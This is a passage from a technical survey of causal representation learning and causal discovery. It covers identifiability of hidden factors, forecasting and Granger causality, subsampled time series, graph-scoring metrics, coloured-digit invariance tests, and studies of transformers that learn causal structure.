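| Process over time | First-order, with fixed mechanisms | Finite order, with fixed mechanisms |
| Effects within a time step | None | None |
| Noise | Independent between factors | Independent between factors and over time |
| Step from factors to images | Invertible, with separate image noise allowed | Invertible, without noise |
| Further requirement | A record of which factors somebody intervened on at each step | The past must alter the factors' distributions in sufficiently varied ways |
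| What the method recovers | The part of each factor that the interventions change | Each factor, apart from its label and scale |

The proofs rely on the true factors being independent of one another given the previous state. Any alternative set of factors must also have this property, and mixing two true factors usually destroys it. Lippe and colleagues describe one exception, a ball that moves in two dimensions. If both of its coordinates are normally distributed with constant variance, any other pair of perpendicular axes describes the movement equally well. Interventions on one coordinate alone identify the true axes, but interventions that always change both coordinates or neither do not.

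Even suitable interventions may reveal only part of a factor. In another example, a ball is in one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the other box without changing its position relative to the walls. CITRIS can then identify that the intervention controls which box the ball is in, but it cannot tell which factor the relative position belongs to.

TDRL does not use interventions, but it requires stronger assumptions about the noise. Yao and colleagues take the logarithm of each factor's probability density given the previous state, differentiate it once and twice with respect to the factor, and then differentiate both results with respect to the previous state. With n factors this gives 2n vectors, which must be linearly independent. Additive normal noise of constant variance violates this condition because the logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, so its second derivative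 is constant and half of the vectors are zero. Normal noise is the most convenient choice, but with it the method no longer guarantees that the factors can be recovered, much as normal noise in linear equations can leave causal directions undetermined in ordinary causal discovery.

Lippe and colleagues tested CITRIS on videos of a rendered teapot whose position, rotation and lighting changed over time, with an intervention on each factor in about 10% of steps. Its two versions recovered the factors with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1, against 0.65 to 0.78 for the other methods. The researchers had built the data to meet the conditions of their theorem, so the test shows that the method works where the theorem applies. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports that CITRIS failed on a simple optical device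 and on a simulated copy of it.

Later methods allow effects within a time step but need other assumptions. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a successor called iCITRIS requires interventions that cut a factor off from all its usual causes. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, object that nobody can intervene on the knee of a person who is walking. They instead assume that there are few arrows between factors, just as a body has few connections between its joints. Their method recovers the factors, but it generally recovers the graph only up to its Markov equivalence class.

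### Why a good forecaster finds the causes

When the variables are visible, the same assumptions have an awkward consequence. If every cause comes before its effect, nothing is hidden, the noise is independent, and the data are faithful to the graph, then the smallest set of past variables that predicts a variable as well as possible is exactly its parents.

A variable Y at time t affects nothing in the past, so by the Markov condition it is independent of the rest of the past given its parents. Its parents therefore predict Y as well as the whole past does.

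It remains to show that no parent can be left out. If a set of past variables omitted a parent P but still predicted Y as well as the whole past does, Y would be independent of P given the other past variables. But P has an arrow straight to Y, and conditioning on other past variables cannot block a direct arrow, so this independence does not follow from the graph and contradicts faithfulness. Every set that predicts Y as well as the whole past must therefore include all the parents, and the smallest such set consists of the parents alone.

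In the two-variable process, an ordinary regression of y_t on the past gives coefficients of 0.5 for both x_{t−1} and y_{t−1}, and zero for everything earlier. A regression of x_t gives 0.5 for x_{t−1} and zero for y_{t−1}. These coefficients match the causal graph, which has no arrow from y to x, even though the regression uses no interventions and does not represent causes.

The economist Clive Granger proposed a test of this kind in 1969. X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves predictions of Y that already use the past of Y and all the other variables. Wang and colleagues extend the idea from the average of Y to its whole distribution, because some causes change only how much a variable fluctuates. They measure how sensitive the probability of Y is to each past variable, and prove that under the assumptions above and some smoothness conditions, this sensitivity is positive for Y's parents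 and zero for all other variables.

They use the theorem to read causal graphs out of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, after training them only to forecast. Their title calls the transformer inherently a causal learner, but they also state that any model that fits the distribution well would work. The causal information comes from the assumptions about the data. A high score on a benchmark that satisfies these assumptions is evidence of good forecasting, but it cannot show that a method has any causal ability beyond that.

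Noise is essential to the result. Butler and colleagues give an example without any:

X_t = 3.9(X_{t−1} − X_{t−1}²)

Y_t = Y_{t−1}(3.7 − 3.7Y_{t−1} − 0.74X_{t−1})

X affects Y, and Y does not affect X. But two successive values of Y are enough to solve the second equation for X, and the first equation then gives every later value of X. The past of Y therefore predicts X perfectly, and Butler and colleagues warn that a test based on prediction can report an arrow from Y to X. The proof fails because X's own past becomes irrelevant once we know Y's past, and this independence does not follow from the graph. With noise in both equations, X could no longer be recovered exactly from Y.

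### Looking too rarely

Real measurements are often slower than the process they record. Share prices react to an interest rate decision within minutes, but a researcher may have only monthly figures. In the two-variable process, suppose that someone sees only every second step. Substituting the equations for step t − 1 into those for step t gives

x_t = 0.25x_{t−2} + (n_t + 0.5n_{t−1})

y_t = 0.5x_{t−2} + 0.25y_{t−2} + (m_t + 0.5m_{t−1} + 0.5n_{t−1})

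The terms in brackets are the noise in the slower series. Both contain 0.5n_{t−1}, so their covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| | Every step | Every second step |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of earlier x in the equation for x | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Coefficient of earlier x in the equation for y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient of earlier y in the equation for y | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the noise in x | 1 | 1.25 |
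| Variance of the noise in y | 1 | 1.5 |
| Covariance of the two noise terms | 0 | 0.25 |

The slower series is still a first-order process, because the noise in each observation arose after the previous one. But the noise terms for x_t and y_t are no longer independent, because the unseen value x_{t−1} affects both. If the noise is normal, a model with independent noise can still fit the data exactly by adding an arrow from x_t to y_t, which gives y_t = 0.2x_t + 0.45x_{t−2} + 0.25y_{t−2} plus noise. This equation implies that raising x by one unit immediately raises y by 0.2, but the true immediate effect is zero.

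Slow sampling can also make an indirect cause look direct. If V₃ affects V₁ and V₁ affects V₂ one step later, then V₃ seems to affect V₂ directly in a series that records only every second step. Hyttinen and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to control V₂ might then conclude that they had to intervene on both V₁ and V₃, when intervening on V₁ would be enough.

They also cite a proof that the original graph is in general impossible to recover, even for someone who knows how many steps are missing. A small example makes this plausible. In one model, x and y affect only each other:

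x_t = 0.5y_{t−1} + n_t

y_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + m_t

In another model, each affects only itself:

x_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + n_t

y_t = 0.5y_{t−1} + m_t

If n and m have the same distribution, the two models produce identically distributed data when sampled every second step. Both give two unrelated series in which each sampled value is a quarter of the previous sampled value plus noise of variance 1.25. But raising x raises y one step later in the first model and never affects y in the second.

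*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless describes a method that recovers the whole graph without assuming a particular form for the equations. It uses a variable's later recorded value as a stand-in for the unrecorded one, which works only if the recorded value depends on the unrecorded one. In the model where x and y affect only each other, the recorded values of x never depend on its unrecorded values, so no such stand-in exists.

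Butler and colleagues note that moderately slower sampling can smooth out irrelevant fluctuations and make real influences easier to detect. But if the gap between samples exceeds the delay between cause and effect, the two appear simultaneous and their order is lost.

### Hiding a variable with a memory

Hiding a variable can destroy the first-order property. Suppose that

h_t = 0.8h_{t−1} + n_t

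y_t = h_{t−1} + m_t

where the noise has variance 1 as before. If h is the fertility of a field and y its harvest, a good harvest could be due to good soil or good weather, and two good harvests are stronger evidence of good soil than one. The best linear forecast of y from its last two values gives the latest value a weight of 0.48 and the one before it a weight of 0.19. Each earlier harvest improves the forecast a little more, so no finite number of past values is enough. Together h and y form a first-order process, but y alone is not a Markov process of any finite order.

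A method that infers arrows from predictions would conclude that each harvest affects many later ones, although no harvest affects any other. If h also affected a second crop, the method would find false arrows between the crops as well. Wang and colleagues found that their transformers became less accurate as they added 3, 5 and then 10 hidden variables to the generator. As part of their proposed remedy, they pass the transformer's graph to a conventional method designed for hidden causes, which removes some of the false arrows.

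A hidden shock doesn't do this damage if it hits x and y at the same moment and is drawn independently at each step. The past then carries no information about it, so the best forecast still uses only the true parents. But if the shock reaches x one step before y, the past of x helps to predict y and a false arrow appears. Wang and colleagues therefore make a weaker assumption than causal sufficiency. They allow hidden causes that, given a variable's parents, are unrelated to the rest of the recorded past.

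### Generators that relax the assumptions

Several generators let users break these assumptions. The simulator that Wang and colleagues used has separate settings for the number of hidden variables, how strongly those variables depend on their own past, and how strongly the noise depends on its own past. They set both dependencies to zero in most of their tests. To break causal stationarity, they divided a series into as many as ten segments, each with its own randomly drawn graph.

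The toolkit by Ferdous and Gani allows each variable's noise to depend on its own past. In the harvest example, h acts as this kind of noise in y because it affects only y. It confounds nothing, but it makes y's past useful for prediction and suggests arrows that do not exist. Their main tests draw new, normally distributed noise at every step, so they do not show how well methods work when noise depends on its past. One version of the tests relaxes stationarity by letting the strength of the arrows change steadily over time.

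Feedback is easier to include in a time series than in a single table. In the model where x and y affect only each other, a graph with one point per variable has a cycle. Giving each variable a separate point at each time step removes the cycle, so the proof of the Markov condition still holds. Herman and colleagues allow such loops in their time-series generator. The designer has to make sure that influences fade. With coefficients of 0.5, a change in x returns to x after two steps at a quarter of its size, but with coefficients of 1.1 it would return 21% larger and keep growing. Ferdous and Gani redraw the weights until disturbances die out. Feedback within a single time step remains difficult because the equations may have no solution or several.

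*CausalTime* (2023), a generator fitted to real time series, keeps most of the standard assumptions, including faithfulness, causal sufficiency and no effects within a time step. Its documentation describes the last as a strong assumption, because many real series are sampled too slowly for it to hold. The generator also limits how far back an influence can reach because most causal discovery algorithms do not search for longer lags, although many real series have them.

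## What kind of test separates causal from associative learning?

The usual way to test a learning method is to train it on part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest. A good score shows that the method predicts well on data of the same kind, but it is not evidence that the method has learned any causes. Models can make the same predictions for every observation and still make different predictions for interventions, as A → B and B → A did in the two-variable example.

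This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem, the result of Bareinboim and colleagues that data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost never determine the answers to questions at higher levels. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that observations never determine the results of all interventions without added assumptions. The exceptions are between interventions and counterfactuals. For example, if a model contains no randomness, experiments determine its counterfactuals.

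In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, two fair coins determine whether each patient takes a drug and whether they recover. In one model, the first coin determines whether the patient takes the drug and the second whether they recover, so the drug has no effect. In the other model, patients take the drug if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin is heads. The drug also cures anyone whose first coin is tails and whose second is heads, but these patients never take it unless someone makes them, because their coins don't match. Both models produce the same records, in which half of the patients recover whether or not they took the drug. If doctors gave the drug to everyone, half would recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

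More observational data would not help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from observations. Suppose two models fit the observations equally well but give different answers to 40% of the questions about interventions. Any answer to one of those questions is wrong for at least one of the models. The method's error rates for the two models therefore add up to at least 40%, so one of them is at least 20%, however many observations the method has. The missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a fixed-length description covers all the observational answers, while the answers about interventions need a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables.

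A good forecaster reveals the causes if the assumptions in the previous section hold, but a good forecasting score cannot confirm that they do.

### Tests that go beyond fresh data

Researchers have several better tests, and most of them need a generator or at least an experiment.

| Test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the learned graph with the true one | The method finds arrows in data like these, unless the generator left a clue | The method missed something, or the data do not determine the arrows |
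| Predict the results of interventions that were not in the training data | The method has these effects right | It relied on associations, or it lacked the information to do better |
| Remove or reverse an association that held in training | The method does not depend much on that association, though it may depend on another | It does depend on it |
| Change one cause for the same unit, keeping the noise (a counterfactual pair) | The method is right about individual cases | It may still be right on average |
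| Set a unit inside a neural network to a chosen value | The network uses that unit in the way the causal model implies | It reaches its answers in another way, or the researchers picked the wrong unit |
| Take away information that a causal reasoner would need | If the score drops to chance, the rest of the question does not give the answer away | If the score stays high, something else does |

The most common test in causal discovery compares the learned graph with the true one, but a perfect result can be suspicious. In the two-variable example, the data don't favor either direction, so a method that always got the arrow right would have to be using an unintended clue. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that many popular generators leave such a clue. Where only the Markov equivalence class is identifiable, a fair test compares the method's output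 with that class.

The aspirin data best illustrate the last test in the table. Suppose a model receives data on severity, aspirin and later pain, and correctly concludes that aspirin helps. If the severity column is removed, the remaining data no longer show whether aspirin helps. If the model still answers correctly, its answer probably came from its earlier training.

### Scoring a learned graph

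The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the corrections that would turn the learned graph into the true one:

SHD = missing arrows + extra arrows + reversed arrows

Some authors count a reversed arrow twice. The F1 score combines two shares, the share of learned arrows that are right and the share of true arrows that the method found:

F1 = 2 × correct arrows / (learned arrows + true arrows)

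The structural intervention distance (SID) measures how badly the graph would mislead someone who used it to predict interventions:

SID = number of ordered pairs (i, j) for which the learned graph gives the wrong p(x_j | do(x_i))

To predict the effect of i on j, the user looks up the learned parents of i. If j is one of them, the user concludes that i has no effect on j. Otherwise the user compares cases in which those parents have the same values.

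The true headache graph is S → T, S → P and T → P, where S is severity, T aspirin and P later pain. Its three variables form six ordered pairs. Here is what each score makes of a single mistake:

| Mistake in the learned graph | SHD | F1 | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| T → P missing | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| S → T missing | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| S → T reversed | 1 | 0.67 | 4 |

If the graph omits S → T, the arrow from severity to aspirin, aspirin seems to have no causes, so the user does not adjust for severity. The user then misestimates aspirin's effect on later pain and wrongly concludes that aspirin changes the original severity. Omitting T → P, the arrow from aspirin to later pain, causes fewer errors by this measure. A user who adjusts for severity still finds aspirin's effect in the data, and the only error is that later pain appears to affect who took aspirin.

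SHD and SID can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. If the true graph is a chain of ten variables with nine arrows, a method that outputs no arrows has an SHD of 9, and one that draws an arrow from every variable to every later one has an SHD of 36. But the SID is 45 for the empty graph and 0 for the full one, because adjusting for unnecessary earlier variables does no harm here.

### Scoring effects and hidden factors

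Write τ_i for the true effect of a treatment on person i, and τ̂_i for the method's estimate. With n people, the two usual scores are

error in the average effect = |mean of τ̂_i − mean of τ_i|

error in individual effects = √(mean of (τ̂_i − τ_i)²)

Suppose that aspirin lowers one person's pain by 3 points and another's by 1, and a method estimates 2 for both. Its estimate of the average effect is correct, but its estimate for each person is off by 1 point. Only a simulation supplies the true individual effects needed to measure that second error.

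When a method has to infer hidden factors from images or other raw data, researchers often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They match each of the d true factors z_i with a different learned factor ẑ, choosing the matching π that gives the highest total:

MCC = largest value, over all matchings π, of the mean of |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|

If the true factors z₁ and z₂ are independent with variance 1, and the learned ones are −3z₂ and z₁, the MCC is 1, because order, sign and scale do not affect it. If the learned factors are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, every correlation between a true and a learned factor has absolute value 0.71, so the MCC is also 0.71. This is the lowest score any rotation of two factors can get, so 0.71 is a much worse result than it appears.

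*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) uses "strong" identifiability for recovery of the true factors up to order and scale, and "weak" identifiability for recovery up to an invertible linear mixture. The mixture above contains all the information in the true factors, so it would predict anything just as well as they do. But an intervention on z₁ alone would change both learned factors, so they do not correspond to separate causes.

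### The coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known test that reverses an association. Its program labels images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as class 0 and 5 to 9 as class 1, and flips a quarter of the labels at random. It then colours class 1 red and class 0 green, but uses the wrong colour with a probability of 20% in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set. The digit affects the label and the label affects the colour, so repainting an image would not change its label.

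| Accuracy | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |
| Rule that uses only colour | 85% | 10% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Training rewarded the ordinary network for relying on colour. In the training sets, colour is right and shape wrong for 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the images, while shape is right and colour wrong for 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11%, so the best strategy is to follow colour every time and ignore shape. No rule can average more than 85% on fresh images of this kind, so the network must also have memorized some of the random labels.

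Arjovsky and colleagues' method, IRM, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training set. Colour does not qualify because it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other. Shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both sets, so it qualifies.

### Later tests of the same design

IRM's success proved fragile. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods under equal conditions on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the methods designed for changing conditions. On the digits with mostly wrong colours, both ordinary training and IRM scored about 10% when their settings were chosen without data from the test set.

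Every method has settings, and the natural way to choose them is by accuracy on held-back training images. In those images, colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy and shape with 75%, so this favours settings that let the network use colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports the same difficulty. IRM easily beat ordinary training on the original digits, but selecting by training data would have picked a model that did worse at test than one that ignores the image. On a variant of the digits with different settings, IRM and ordinary training did about equally well.

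Newer methods do better. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) reports a gain of more than 20% on the reversed colours without tuning on them. The method in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) reaches 76% accuracy, about as much as shape allows. Ordinary training, IRM and four other methods stay near 10%. The 2026 method trains a predictor against an adversary that searches for the plausible population on which the predictor does worst. It assumes that the process behind the labels never changes, which is true of the coloured digits by construction but only approximately true of ordinary photographs.

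Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use different versions of the digits. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on shifted data after 500 training images and 90% after 2,000, while a network that saw only grey images reached 82% and 93%. In the original, a network using only shape cannot exceed 75%, so the labels in this version must be less noisy, which makes shape a much more useful cue. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also rotates the digits by known angles, so researchers can vary the angle without changing how reliable the colour is.

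Researchers can't simply remove an association from real data. Mao and Little tried to remove unknown confounding from brain scans by resampling them. An ordinary network that identified types of bleeding was right 91% of the time on the original scans and 64% on the resampled ones. A network trained with their correction scored 87% and 84%. But the correction consists of the same resampling, so the comparison is valid only if the resampling works.

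### Which test items are informative?

A test question can separate causal from associative learning only if reasoning from causes and reasoning from associations lead to different answers. When they lead to the same answer, a correct response does not show which kind of reasoning produced it.

In the coloured digits, the shape rule and the colour rule give different labels for 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the images in the test set, but for only 32.5% of those in the training sets.

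A low share makes a high score nearly worthless. Let q be the share of informative items and A the overall accuracy. Even if a method gets every uninformative item right, its accuracy on the informative ones is at least

(A − (1 − q)) / q

but it need not be any higher. If 10% of the items are informative, a method that always gives the associative answer scores 90%. Another that scores 93% may be right on as few as 30% of the informative items.

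A designer with a generator can measure q directly. For each item, the program computes the causal answer from the equations and the associative answer from a large sample drawn without intervention. It scores both answers by the rule it will use to score the method, and counts how often they differ. The value of q depends on the question as well as the model. In the three-equation example with a hidden common cause, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the slope of the fitted line is 0.5 + c/2 and the true effect is 0.5. Suppose the program draws c uniformly from −2 to 2. If the question is whether raising X raises Y, the slope gives the wrong answer only when c is below −1, so a quarter of the items are informative. If the question is how large the effect is, to within 0.1, 90% of the items are informative.

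A test item must also be answerable. Someone who receives only X and Y cannot work out the effect in this example, so a wrong answer would not count against their causal reasoning. The designer has to supply the missing information, for example by adding the column for U or some experimental results.

There is more than one associative strategy. Once U is in the table, a method that always adjusts for every other variable gets the right answer without considering causes. The same method fails when the question is about the total effect of headache severity on later pain. A worse headache makes people more likely to take aspirin, which offsets part of the pain, and adjusting for aspirin leaves this offset out of the estimate. A careful designer would compute q against each simple strategy and report the smallest value.

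Khanzadeh and colleagues applied this logic to images of three digits, in which the first digit determines which of the other two decides the label. During training, large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones. When the researchers recoloured or replaced a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. Labels based on colour differ from those based on shape equally often, so the networks had learned colour. Although their accuracy was 74%, they were apparently failing on nearly all the edits for which shape and colour give different labels. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, the error fell to 3% as the number of training images grew, because the training data now included cases in which shape and colour disagreed.

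The same researchers also choose test items automatically. They start with a set of candidate explanations of a network. They make the edit that uses the fewest resources among those whose effects the candidates predict differently, then discard the candidates that the result contradicts. They repeat this until no permitted edit can distinguish the remaining candidates. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image and about an eighth of the resources that random edits used. In all 1,728 runs where the set included the correct explanation, the remaining candidates correctly predicted the effect of every permitted edit.

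The procedure fails if the correct explanation is missing from the set. In some networks, the internal unit that seemed to represent the first digit had no influence on the output. Every candidate explanation implied that it did, so testing this would not have distinguished between them, and with the larger range of edits 97% of the procedure's runs ended in a false guarantee. Twenty additional random edits exposed 69% of these false guarantees. A test set should therefore include some random items as well as informative ones, because designers can only look for disagreements between explanations they have thought of.

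## Do neural networks trained on generated data recover its causal structure?

A network trained to predict generated data may learn to represent the generator's causal graph, because knowing which variables matter helps with prediction. However, the training does not directly reward it for finding the graph. Researchers can check whether it has done so by comparing the network's internal representations with the known graph. In most experiments so far, the networks have learned what good prediction requires. This sometimes matches the causal graph, but the experiments rarely include cases where the two differ.

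### A hidden graph among positions

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, trained transformers on sequences of symbols, called tokens. A hidden graph determined which earlier position each position depended on. For example, positions 2 and 3 might both depend on position 1, and position 4 on position 2. The graph was the same in every sequence, but each sequence had a newly drawn transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each symbol at a position given the symbol at the position it depends on. The last token was random, and the network had to predict the token that would follow it.

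The network can estimate the table only from the sequence, so it has to identify each position's parent. If the last token is C, it must find the positions whose parent held a C and count how often each symbol appears there.

The networks had two attention layers, which let each position in a sequence draw information from earlier ones. In one experiment with ten symbols and sequences of 20 tokens, the first layer's weights for pairs of positions came to match the hidden graph, and the second layer used this to find the relevant examples. The same pattern appeared with other graphs. When positions had several parents, the trained networks spread the graph over several attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer.

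Nichani and colleagues also prove that a simplified network learns this solution in training if each position has at most one parent. How training adjusts the weight between two positions depends on how much information their tokens carry about each other. A token shares at least as much information with its parent as with any other earlier token, because the other earlier tokens are related to it only through that parent. For example, if two symbols are equally common and each token copies its parent's symbol 90% of the time, it matches its grandparent's symbol only 82% of the time.

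Training therefore strengthens the largest association, which in these data is always with the direct cause. The arrows point forward because each token depends only on earlier ones, a rule the transformer's design also imposes. If a program wrote a chain backwards, drawing each token from the one after it, neighbouring tokens would still be the most closely associated, so the network would presumably learn the same weights with every arrow reversed. If the token at position 1 were missing, positions 2 and 3 would remain associated without an arrow between them. The experiment includes neither case and no interventions, so it does not show that the network learns anything beyond what prediction needs.

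### Choosing a lag within the sequence

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, vary the causal graph between sequences while keeping the transition matrix fixed. Each token depends on the one k steps earlier, and the generating program draws k for each sequence from a short list such as 1, 2 and 3. The network has to infer k from the sequence. The best possible forecast averages the forecasts for every k, weighted by how probable each k is given the tokens so far.

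Suppose that k is equally likely to be 1 or 2, that there are two symbols, A and B, and that each token after the first two repeats the one k steps back with probability 0.9. The first two tokens are random. After the sequence A B A, k = 2 is nine times as likely as k = 1. After A B A B, it is 81 times as likely, and the next token is A with a probability of 89%.

D'Angelo and colleagues worked out by hand how a transformer with three attention layers can do this:

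1. The first layer calculates, for each token and each candidate lag, how probable the token was given the earlier one.
2. The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence, with one attention head for each lag.
3. The third layer gives the most weight to the lag with the highest average and copies the token from that distance.

Networks trained from scratch performed as well as the hand-built one and showed the same attention patterns. Networks with only two attention layers could not solve the task. The hand-built network does not compute the exact Bayesian weights, but in certain cases the lag it chooses approaches the most likely one as the sequence grows.

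This is more flexible than storing one fixed graph, but the network selects among structures it met in training, as the best forecast requires. Predicting after an intervention would require a different inference. If somebody had set the fourth token in the sequence A B A B to B, that token would be no evidence about the lag, and the probability of an A next would be 82% instead of 89%. A network that sees only the symbols cannot tell whether the token was set or generated. A generator could mark the tokens that somebody set, and a test could then show whether the network ignores them when it infers the lag but still uses them to predict later tokens.

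### Reading a graph from a forecaster

Wang and colleagues prove that a good forecasting model's sensitivity to each past variable reveals the causal graph under assumptions including faithfulness, no effects within a time step, and limits on hidden causes. They test this with transformers. Their basic generator uses linear equations and has ten variables, each with about three direct causes, at delays of up to five steps. To build a graph from the sensitivities, they keep the three past values that most affect the forecast of each variable.

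On these data, the transformer's graphs had an average F1 score of 0.95. VAR-LiNGAM, an older method designed for linear equations, scored 0.98. With 25 variables and nonlinear equations, the transformer scored 0.60, the next best method scored 0.39, and VAR-LiNGAM found no correct arrows.

The rule of keeping three causes per variable affects these scores. It gives the method a fact about the generator, the average number of causes, that a researcher with real data would not know. It also limits the score, because with ten variables the method always lists 30 arrows, even if the true graph has fewer. This matters most when the generator hides variables, since the arrows from hidden variables no longer count. The reported error counts make it possible to work out how many true arrows remained:

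| Hidden variables | True arrows, on average | Best possible F1 when listing 30 arrows | Transformer's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The transformer found every true arrow in all four settings. Its score fell because the rule forced it to add more and more false ones. The rule would have done this whether or not the hidden variables misled the transformer, so the fall does not show whether they did. DYNOTEARS, a method that penalizes extra arrows, scored between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout. Passing the transformer's graph to a second method raised its scores, but part of that gain may come from deleting the extra arrows.

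The transformer did worse when the causal structure changed within a series. With a million observations, its F1 was 0.79 for a series of two segments with different graphs, 0.50 for five segments and 0.25 for ten. No other method in the comparison did better, but an F1 of 0.25 means that most of the arrows were wrong or missing.

These results are not specific to transformers, as the theorem implies. A convolutional network, an older and simpler design, did about as well in many settings. On semi-synthetic medical data, a plain two-layer network ranked true arrows above false ones 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the transformer.

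As an interventional check, Wang and colleagues also shifted each input of the trained network by one standard deviation and found that the resulting changes in the forecast correlated strongly with the sensitivities. This confirms that the sensitivities describe the network correctly, but it leaves open whether the network has learned the generator's causal structure. For example, if a hidden shock reaches x one step before it reaches y, shifting x would change the network's forecast of y, but setting x in the generator would not change y. A stricter test would intervene in the generator and compare the result with the forecast.

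### Evidence for a hidden common cause

The distinction between causal mechanisms inside a model and the causal processes behind its data is central to *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026). In their view, the experiments by Nichani and colleagues blur the two. Each token in those experiments depends on a fixed earlier position, so an attention pattern that tracks positions matches the true process by design.

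In their own generator, position carries no such information. The generator has three contexts, each with a parent variable that affects two child variables. Each variable is either + or −. The parent is + half the time, and each child takes the parent's value with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. Each context has its own six symbols, one for each value of each variable. The generator draws values for the three variables and writes the corresponding symbols in random order.

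If p = 0.8 and the first symbol shows that one child is +, the parent has an 80% chance of being +. If the second child is also +, the chance rises to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. If the children disagree, it is 50%. Each child raises or lowers the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of + and −) by the same amount, so two agreeing children shift the log-odds twice as far as one.

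The researchers trained 45 networks, each with only 4,051 parameters. For each network, they chose one of three contexts and withheld the parent in that context whenever both children came before it. The network could predict the parent in those cases only by carrying over how evidence accumulates in the other two contexts.

The networks recovered the causal structure approximately. In the withheld cases, they were particularly good at predicting that the missing symbol belonged to the parent. Their probabilities in these cases were about ten times further from the exact Bayesian answer than on average, but still much closer to it than a random baseline. The evidence was correct after one child. After two agreeing children, it increased to less than twice that amount.

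Mohammadpour and Franke also worked out how the networks count. Each symbol's representation has one part for the variable and another for its value. An attention layer roughly averages the representations of the two symbols. If two children agree, the value part keeps its size, but the variable part shrinks because the children are different variables. The network's last step rescales the representation to a standard size, which enlarges the value part and strengthens the prediction. In the withheld cases, the representation shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, which explains why the networks were underconfident.

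The most demanding test changed the internal belief directly. After one child, the researchers pushed the value part toward + or − and recorded the predictions for both the parent and the other child. If P_X and P_Y are the probabilities that the parent and the other child are +, Bayes's rule requires

2P_Y − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P_X − 1)

With p = 0.8, a probability of 94% for the parent implies 76% for the other child. The networks' predictions stayed close to this relation however far the researchers pushed, especially when p was 0.9. One internal quantity thus serves as an estimate of the common cause's probability and determines both predictions.

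This is stronger evidence than a good score on familiar data. But the researchers helped the networks by saving many snapshots of each one during training and keeping the one closest to the exact Bayesian answer, which nobody would know for real data. The parent is also not fully hidden, because its symbol appears in other sequences. A cause that never appears would be harder to learn about, and Mohammadpour and Franke suggest this case as a next step.

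The data cannot reveal the parent's exact causal role, because a chain in which one child affects the parent and the parent affects the other child would produce the same probabilities. Interventions would distinguish the two structures. If somebody sets the first child to +, the parent is + with a probability of 50% in the true graph and 80% in the chain. A generator could include marked interventions of this kind in the training data for two contexts but not the third. If the networks then ignored an intervened child when predicting its parent in the third context, they would have learned a general rule about interventions.

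### What an agent's choices reveal

Unlike a forecaster, an agent intervenes on its environment when it acts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning an approximation of the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

The environment has to be a controlled Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The theorem also assumes that:

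- there are finitely many states and at least two actions;
- some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other;
- the probabilities do not change over time;
- the agent observes the full state and does not choose at random.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If P is the true probability of some transition, the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

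|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

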